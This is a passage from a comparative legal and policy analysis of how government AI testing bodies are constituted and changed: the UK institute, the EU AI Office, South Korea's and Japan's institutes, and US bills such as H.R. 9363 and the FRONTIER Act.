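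Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, welcomed the prospect of tests for security risks but warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

Ministers have continued to give the institute new tasks by announcement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2026 speech that the institute would help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

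### The statute that ministers promised

On 26 July 2024, less than seven months before he renamed the institute, Kyle said in his statement *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024) that a planned AI law would put it on "a statutory footing" and give it "a permanent remit". The same law would set requirements for the few developers of the most powerful models.

That November he added that the law would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not manage day to day. It was then a directorate of his ministry, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reports that he repeated the plan to MPs in December and assured developers that the law would not make testing conditions stricter than the voluntary ones.

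By 3 February 2025 the wording was weaker. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) promised only that legislation would "strengthen the role" of the institute. That alone does not prove that ministers had dropped the plan, but the bill never appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress on it under Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that Narayan's plans contained no new regulatory power and no timetable. At the end of November 2026, 28 months after Kyle's promise, the institute still had no statute.

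Some MPs now want a different kind of law. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, listed ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of any legal power to access models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee proposes a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause risky training or block a release. The institute would stay separate and supply technical evidence.

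Kyle's plan aimed both to make the institute permanent and to set binding rules for developers. The committee's plan would set binding rules but would not necessarily help make the institute permanent. It would also let the institute keep cooperating with companies while another body enforced the rules.

### How British ministers move functions

The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 lets the government transfer legal functions from one minister to another by an Order in Council, which the King makes on ministers' advice. Parliament can annul an ordinary transfer but does not have to approve it first.

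Many changes do not need legislation. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023), if a law names a particular minister as the holder of a function, the law must be amended before the function can move, which an order under the 1975 Act can do. Other work moves by an administrative decision called "entrustment".

The memorandum accompanied a reorganisation that created four new departments. The Prime Minister announced the reorganisation on 7 February 2023, and the government made the order, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), on 4 April. The order came into force on 3 May, almost three months after the announcement. Work that could move by entrustment had already moved. An earlier order, *The Secretaries of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2016), also came into force four weeks after the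 government made it.

A British statute would therefore protect an institute's place in government much less than an American one. For example, the unit that screens foreign investments for security risks has moved twice without an act of Parliament. Parliament had given the screening powers to "the Secretary of State", a title that several cabinet ministers share. In 2023 the Prime Minister wanted a Cabinet Office minister without that title to take over, so an order allowed that minister to use the powers too. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister moved the unit again, to the business department.

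The AI institute moved in the same reshuffle. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Burnham took office on 20 July and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the Cabinet Office would take over the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. No law assigned the institute's work to a particular minister, so entrusting it to another minister was enough to move it.

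The ministry's statutory functions were more complicated. On 21 July, Lisa Nandy became Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Privy Council's record (2026) lists two older offices in brackets after her new title, one of which is Science, Innovation and Technology, probably because existing laws still named the old offices.

The move had drawbacks unrelated to the institute's legal form. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and much more in lost productivity. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. The AI institute moved as a unit, so it probably faced less disruption than the teams Burnham divided between departments.

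### Why the British institute kept its money and influence

In 2026 the UK institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That sum must cover several years, because estimates of the institute's yearly budget are much smaller. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

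In late November 2026 the British institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks of advanced AI. He asked it to publish the letter, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes both the letter and his response. AI had seemed a minor subject for him in July. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions with changing his mind.

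Agreement between the parties is one explanation. A Conservative government founded the institute and, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government), argued for binding requirements on developers of highly capable models. Labour took office in July 2024 with a similar commitment and kept the institute. By the end of 2026, the institute had served three prime ministers from two parties.

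Another explanation is cabinet government, in which a prime minister with a majority controls the departments and can usually get a budget through Parliament. This helps explain how Burnham could move the institute within days and give it more money within months. It does not explain why he wanted to, because he could have used the same powers to close the institute. He did dissolve its parent ministry, which had statutory functions that the institute lacked. The statistical work on executive agencies also found that British ministers have tended to close agencies that earlier ministers created.

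Party agreement therefore probably explains the institute's survival better, and cabinet government explains the speed of the changes. Agreement may also help explain why the institute has no statute. In Moe's theory, politicians write a mandate into law because they fear that opponents will undo it, and British ministers have had little reason to fear that so far. No government hostile to AI testing has taken office in London, so nobody knows how the institute would fare under one.

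The institute is also useful to ministers of either party. Britain relies mostly on models that foreign companies control, and the institute's expertise in testing them gives Britain something to offer in international talks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the institute could act as an honest broker because neither of the AI superpowers created it. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

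The UK institute's weakest point is access to models, which depends on the goodwill of companies and, indirectly, of the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute said in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (Indian Express) reports the letter and Narayan's later announcement that tests of the latest models were under way.

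A statute that only made the institute permanent would not have prevented this. A legal power to demand models might have helped, but American companies would have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments. A British law could do little about a model that a company had decided not to offer in Britain.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before the AI Act came into force on 1 August. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. Under Article 3 of the Act, references to the AI Office mean the Commission. The Commission could therefore rename or rearrange the office on its own, but it would still have to perform the tasks the Act gives the office.

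Those tasks come with powers that the British and American institutes lack. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer for breaking the rules. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Under the Act's timetable, the developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later.

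The EU took more than three years to pass the Act. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added them during negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT appeared. If the Act had passed quickly in its original form, it would have needed an amendment almost at once.

The legislators tried to avoid the same problem with the strictest duties, which apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, some dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. Ordinary models may also exceed it if computing power gets cheaper.

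The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power granted in a law:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
3. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
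4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

Either Parliament or the Council can block the act on its own. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power completely. This arrangement resembles the one-chamber veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, so Congress could not simply copy it. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

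The Commission can act more quickly on a single model. Under Article 52, it can classify a model that is below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the model's number of users and how independently it can act. A panel of scientists can prompt this by sending the Commission a warning. Delegated acts can also update the criteria, but adding a new enforcement power or removing a developer's main duties requires an amendment.

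The first large amendment was the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It mainly delayed when duties begin. The start date for duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

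The Commission wanted the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Legislators had fixed the start date in the Act without knowing when the standards would be ready, and they changed it only six days before the deadline. The change took eight months, which is fast for EU legislation, but Parliament and the Council knew that the original date would apply if they failed to agree. They would not be under the same pressure to replace an outdated test for dangerous capabilities.

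The Commission's proposal would also make the AI Office, instead of national authorities, the supervisor of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. Moving a task between levels of government requires an amendment, because the authority responsible for it is set in the Act.

### South Korea's institute and presidential decrees

South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. It opened shortly before the AI Basic Act passed. The Act came into force on 22 January 2026, so the institute could work for almost fourteen months before its statutory basis took effect.

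Article 12 of the Act lists the institute's work, which includes analysing risks, researching ways to evaluate AI and cooperating with other countries. A presidential decree can add other safety work to the list, and a decree also sets out how the institute operates. The government can therefore expand the institute's role without returning to the National Assembly, but it cannot use a decree to remove tasks listed in the Act.

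The Act also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks, but leaves the size threshold to a presidential decree. The government set it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. To change a decree, a ministry normally publishes a draft for about 40 days of comment, the government's legal office reviews it, and the cabinet considers it before the president signs. The Assembly cannot veto the change, so this delegation gives the executive more freedom than the European one does.

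The institute has already survived a change in the president's party. The Assembly passed the law less than two weeks after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, and Lee Jae-myung of the main opposition party won the June 2025 election that followed. The law was not yet in force when Lee took office, so it does not explain the institute's survival. Lee's party had also voted for the law.

### Japan's institute inside an existing agency

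Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute in December 2023, two months before it opened. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that answers to the economy ministry and already worked on cyber security. The agency has a statute, but the institute was created by executive decision, like the US institute at NIST. Several other ministries take part in its work, so more officials have a stake in it, but there are also more people to consult about a change.

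Japan passed its first general AI law on 28 May 2025, three months after the cabinet submitted the bill, and the law took full effect on 1 September. It set up an AI headquarters that includes the whole cabinet and is led by the Prime Minister, and it required the government to write a national AI plan. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies advice, but the law contains no fines.

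The law affected Japan's institute mainly indirectly, by giving the cabinet a regular way to set priorities for it. The law did not re-establish the institute or give it a fixed list of tests. The cabinet adopted the first national plan in December 2025. The plan called for a stronger institute, and the cabinet can revise it without new legislation. By the end of 2025 the institute had worked under three prime ministers, all from the same party, so there is no evidence from Japan about what happens when an opposing party takes over.

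### Comparing the four bodies

Four bodies, none much more than three years old, are too few and too new to show which legal form works best. The EU office enforces rules, while the other three mainly test and advise, and each country has its own party system and relationship with AI companies. Any of these differences could matter more than a statute. Rost compared six AI governance arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and accepts that so few cases can suggest patterns but not establish causes.

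The figures for speed are a little more informative, because they mostly reflect formal procedures. But they are measured from different starting points and leave out the time officials spent deciding what they wanted. None of the four bodies has yet faced a government that wanted to end AI testing.

| Body and legal form | What changed | Who changed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute: departmental decision | Bias removed from its stated focus, criminal misuse team added | Technology Secretary | Same day |
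| | Moved to the Cabinet Office | Prime Minister | Announced two days after he took office |
| EU AI Office: Commission decision, with tasks in a statute | Powers over general-purpose models | European Parliament and Council | More than three years from proposal to law |
| | High-risk duties postponed | European Parliament and Council | Eight months from proposal to law |
| | Systemic-risk threshold (if revised) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after adoption |
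| South Korean institute: executive decision, then statute | Tasks written into law, with more possible by decree | National Assembly | Thirteen months from passage to force |
| Japanese institute: part of an existing agency | National AI plan and cabinet-level headquarters above it | Parliament, then cabinet | Six months from bill to full effect |

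## Draft laws: how a statute can leave room for revision

Members of Congress have tried to write the US institute into law since 2024. That year the House Science Committee approved a bill for a centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. The Senate had its own version. Democratic committee staff told FedScoop that negotiators could settle the differences, but neither bill became law. If the House bill had become law, the word "safety" would have been in a statute when the Commerce Secretary dropped it from the institute's name in 2025.

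The main bill in 2026 is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The House Science Committee rewrote it in an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), added three amendments, and approved the result by 29 votes to none (House Science Committee, *Full Committee Markup*).

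### Who could change each part

The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST within 60 days. The centre's three broad activities would be measuring the risks of AI systems, helping companies and agencies exchange information about those risks, and supporting American leadership in AI research and evaluation. Its director would have a longer list of duties, including offering companies voluntary testing agreements and assessing foreign systems.

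| Part of the mandate | Who could change it | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name and place in NIST | Congress | |
| Ban on regulating companies | Congress | |
| Five-year end date | Congress | |
| Specialists hired on special pay | Congress | Maximum of 15 |
| Systems that the centre concentrates on | Director, with three other officials | Must have implications for national or economic security |
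| Additional tasks | Director | Must serve the three broad activities |
| Publication of test results | Director | Companies' own information stays confidential unless they consent |
| Choice of director | Commerce Secretary | Must have relevant experience |

The director could take "any other action" he considered necessary for the three activities, and could evaluate any AI system he thought relevant. The first activity covers risks "including" those to national and economic security, so the centre could probably measure other risks, such as discrimination. One member withdrew an amendment that would have required assessments of child safety, but the bill would not stop the director from carrying them out.

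The committee adopted three amendments, which cover AI agents, methods for explaining how a system reaches its outputs, and AI systems that do AI research. The director could probably have worked on all three subjects without them. Listing a subject still matters, because permission to do new work does not oblige anyone to do it. Even so, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) calls for tests of automated AI research only "as considered practicable and appropriate".

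In practice, whoever controls the director would hold most of this flexibility. The bill sets no fixed term for the director and does not limit the Secretary's power to dismiss him, so another director could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did. Publishing evaluations would also be optional, so officials could repeat the June 2026 halt without breaking this law.

The bill's figures for funding and staff would be much harder to change. It would authorise $20 million a year, less than the $28 million that NIST planned to spend on the institute in 2027, and limit specialist hires to 15. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called the funding insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the hiring limit. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount of money or number of experts.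 The funding figure matters less than the hiring limit, because an authorisation does not provide any funds and Congress can appropriate more than it has authorised. No official could waive the hiring limit, even if the institute's work grew.

A clause on moving the centre adds little flexibility. The Secretary may study whether to transfer the centre to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it an agency of its own, and must send any such study to Congress within 30 days. The Secretary could order a study without this clause, and would still need a new law to move the centre.

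The centre's name could cause trouble sooner. President Trump's order on "super intelligence" exempts statutory terms, so the centre would have "AI" in its legal name while agencies avoided the term elsewhere. The bill is already inconsistent about the name, since its entry for the law's table of contents still calls the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### A definition that officials can update

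The U.S. House of Representatives draft of 16 June would have had the director define "covered frontier system", publish the definition within 180 days and update it when he saw fit. This is a delegated definition, meaning that the statute uses a term and an official sets and updates its meaning. The committee kept the delegation but changed the term to "covered artificial intelligence system". It also required the director to coordinate the definition with the president's science adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of CISA.

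Coordination would probably slow an update, because three more offices could object. It would also make it harder for one official to narrow the definition quietly. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the four disagree, but the White House would probably decide.

The definition would determine both which systems the centre tests and which companies get the bill's testing agreements and promise of confidentiality. The bill offers these only to "covered entities", which are companies that have shown they can develop or evaluate a covered system. If an update excluded a company's models, the company might lose protection for anything it shared later. The director would therefore have to consider companies' reliance on the old definition as well as changes in the technology.

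Congress could also narrow the centre's work by accident. The bill uses the broad definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. If Congress narrowed that definition after the proposal that President Trump requested in September, the centre's remit would shrink too.

An agency can usually update a definition faster than Congress can, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), by Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, warns that procedure and recent court decisions can still hold the agency back. H.R. 9363 largely avoids the procedural problem because its definition places no duties on companies. The director could probably publish a new version without the public notice and comment that binding federal rules normally require. If Congress later attached binding duties to the definition, companies would have more reason to demand that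 procedure and to challenge the revised definition in court.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, one of the decisions that concerned Bullock and colleagues. For forty years, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But it recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, including the power to define a particular term. In such cases, courts check whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave adequate reasons.

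An express delegation therefore matters more than it did before 2024. If Congress wrote "advanced AI system" into a law without defining it, a judge's reading could replace the agency's. Under H.R. 9363, a judge would start from Congress's instruction that the director write and update the definition. The difference may rarely matter for voluntary tests, since few people could show enough harm to sue, but it would matter much more for a law that fined developers.

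The bill sets looser requirements for when officials must reconsider the definition. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for US environmental, health and safety programmes that both produced new knowledge about the risks they regulated and revised their rules in response. They found few, and their survey does not show that these programmes work better than others.

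The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often missed the deadline, but the deadline gives outsiders a legal basis for complaint.

H.R. 9363 handles the first part of planned adaptation well, by requiring continuing research on how to measure AI capabilities and an annual report to Congress on capabilities that have emerged or plausibly could. The second part depends on the director, who updates the definition only when he considers it appropriate. A duty to review the definition every year and explain any decision to leave it unchanged would add little work. The five-year review interval used for air quality would be far too long for AI.

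### A law that expires after five years

The whole section on the centre would expire five years after it became law. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such sunset clauses have advantages when a problem is new. Legislators can agree more easily to a law they will have to reconsider, and they will know more by then. An end date also strengthens Congress against the executive, because officials who want to keep a programme need Congress to renew it.

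The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás also sees a use for sunset clauses in fast-changing fields, but in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) she stresses that legislators need to evaluate a law before it expires. They often add an end date just to win votes for a bill. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen other states followed within a few years. Several later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom led to the closure of an important agency.

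The homeland security weapons office lost staff as its end date approached and kept operating after the date had passed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some protection from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats, has also outlasted the original date in its sunset clause. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business associations want an extension to 2035, arguing that companies need legal certainty to share information quickly.

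An AI testing centre would depend on the same kind of trust. The end date in H.R. 9363 would remove the promise of confidentiality along with the list of duties, and no clause preserves the promise for information companies have already shared. Other laws protect trade secrets, but a developer might still become cautious about sharing information in the fifth year. By Horn's reasoning, Congress should make the terms people rely on last longer than the tasks, for example by letting the list of duties expire but keeping the confidentiality rules permanent.

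A Commerce Secretary could keep the centre open after the end date by departmental decision, which is how the institute exists now. The end date would therefore be less dangerous than the one for the weapons office, but it would return the institute's future to the Secretary just after Congress had failed to act. The end date also does not quite match the bill's funding period. If the bill became law in January 2027, the section would expire in January 2032, about eight months before the last year of authorised funding ended.

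### Moving cyber tests to an intelligence agency

If H.R. 9363 were law, the president could not move cyber testing entirely from NIST to the NSA. The director would still have to offer companies voluntary agreements to test for national security risks, including cyber risks. The director would also have to assess American and foreign systems, help NIST's laboratories with standards, and consult the Defense Secretary and the intelligence agencies.

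The president could still order a second programme at the NSA and let NIST's shrink, because the bill sets no minimum number of tests. The director would find it harder to exclude cyber capabilities from the definition of a covered system, because the definition must identify systems that matter for national security. Congress would see the centre's budget, goals and performance measures in the annual report, but the bill doesn't require the report to state how many tests the centre ran.

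NIST would keep an advantage that an order could not easily take away. The director would have a right to join any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Under this bill, he would have been in the discussions that led to Executive Order 14409, though other officials could still have ignored him.

Another bill would give the NSA its own statutory role. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release,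 but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

If both bills passed, the confidentiality rule could make the two testers duplicate each other's work. Under H.R. 9363, no government may regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave the centre. The NSA might therefore be unable to base a condition on something the company had disclosed for a voluntary NIST test, and would have to get the information again under its own powers. The rule encourages companies to cooperate, but it would also make it difficult for Congress to turn the centre into the technical arm of a regulator without amending its statute.

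### A centre that licenses auditors

Obernolte had proposed a more powerful centre two weeks earlier, in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft he released on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years. It does not place the centre in NIST. The Commerce Secretary could decide where in the department to put it, and could probably move it later without a new law.

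The draft gives the director 27 duties, from studying the capabilities of advanced AI to listing occupations that need more training. The main new duty is to license independent organisations to audit the developers of the most powerful models. The centre would set the auditors' qualifications, review their findings, suspend auditors that broke the rules and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. It could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without waiting for Congress to approve it.

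Fees would make the centre less vulnerable to budget cuts but would also tie it financially to the companies it oversees. Licensing could make the centre's mandate easier to enforce in court, because an auditor that lost its licence would have standing to sue.

The draft is less flexible about which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the definition doesn't let any official change that number. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

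Some terms in the draft leave more room for judgement. Auditors would check whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. After *Loper Bright*, a court might decide what that requires unless Congress clearly left the judgement to the centre. Developers would have good reason to challenge the centre's interpretation in court, since breaking the draft's transparency rules could cost them up to $1 million a day for each violation.

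The centre would lose its statutory basis after three years. Large developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans. Congress would therefore have at most two years of experience with the plans before deciding whether to renew the centre, which is very little time to judge a new auditing profession.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, would keep the centre in NIST and give it a role closer to traditional standards work. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced it on 26 February 2026. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) emphasises voluntary standards, benchmarks and shared testing facilities with the national laboratories. The bill also covers prize competitions, public datasets and research with allies.

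Young's office describes the new version as reflecting President Trump's AI plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. The bill therefore follows a change the secretary had already made. Matching the current administration's priorities may help a bill pass, but it also gives the next administration a reason to rewrite the statute.

### The bills in December 2026

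None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no bill from the House AI package had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped that sponsors could combine the pieces for a vote in December. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (U.S. Senate, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools*, 2026).

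The sponsors of the Great American draft divided it into separate bills because the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules on audits and transparency became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Baeza Garcia covered in July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The act would also let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Splitting the draft made each part easier to handle but separated the plan for the institute from the binding rules that would have given its findings more force.

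The defence authorisation bill was the most obvious way to pass something quickly, as it had been for the National AI Initiative Act. The House had passed its 2027 version, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The AI measures that lawmakers wanted to attach concern exports of advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). H.R. 9363 is not among them, though negotiators can add provisions until they agree on a final text.

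Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers while President Trump remains in office. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

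Under Moe's theory, the new majority would write a more detailed mandate because it distrusts the officials who would carry it out. President Trump could veto such a bill. A version of H.R. 9363 might have a better chance than most, since committee members from both parties voted for it, but they were agreeing to a body with little money and no power over companies.

### Arguments for codification and against it

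Obernolte's main concern in committee was that the centre would have too many responsibilities for $20 million a year. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, agreed that the figure should rise but did not want a dispute over money to stop the bill. Critics can answer that the institute needs an appropriation more than an authorisation, and Congress could provide one in the next spending law without codifying the institute. Codification would make the funding easier to defend each year but would not guarantee it.

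A statute could in principle protect the centre's independence, but H.R. 9363 offers limited protection. The Associated Press quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hopes that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can make policy on AI. The bill would let the Secretary choose and dismiss the director, and would let the director withhold results. It would require the centre to follow NIST's internal review procedures for publications, but only as far as the director finds practicable. It would not prevent staff from reporting informally to the White House.

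H.R. 9363 would partly meet the White House's argument for bringing the centre closer to decision-makers by giving its director a place in White House discussions and giving Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, a part in writing the definition. The administration could still object that a right to attend meetings does not solve its problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. But a presidential order can deal with those problems whether or not the centre has a statute, so they are not a strong reason to leave it without one.

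Other critics think voluntary testing is too weak to be worth making permanent. Gottheimer argues that the government should see powerful models before developers release them, and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Supporters of H.R. 9363 can reply that Congress could add mandatory reviews in another law, as Gottheimer's bill would do. This reply is weaker on the confidentiality rule, because Congress would probably have to change that rule if it wanted a regulator to use the centre's voluntary tests.

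Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, questions what government testers are for if AI companies are also building their own evaluation teams and hiring outside firms. The Great American draft gave the government a clear role, setting standards for the outside firms and checking their work. H.R. 9363 addresses the question less fully, although its research on measurement could help every tester. If private auditing grows quickly, the director could shift the centre towards writing standards for auditors within its existing duties, but licensing them would need another act of Congress.
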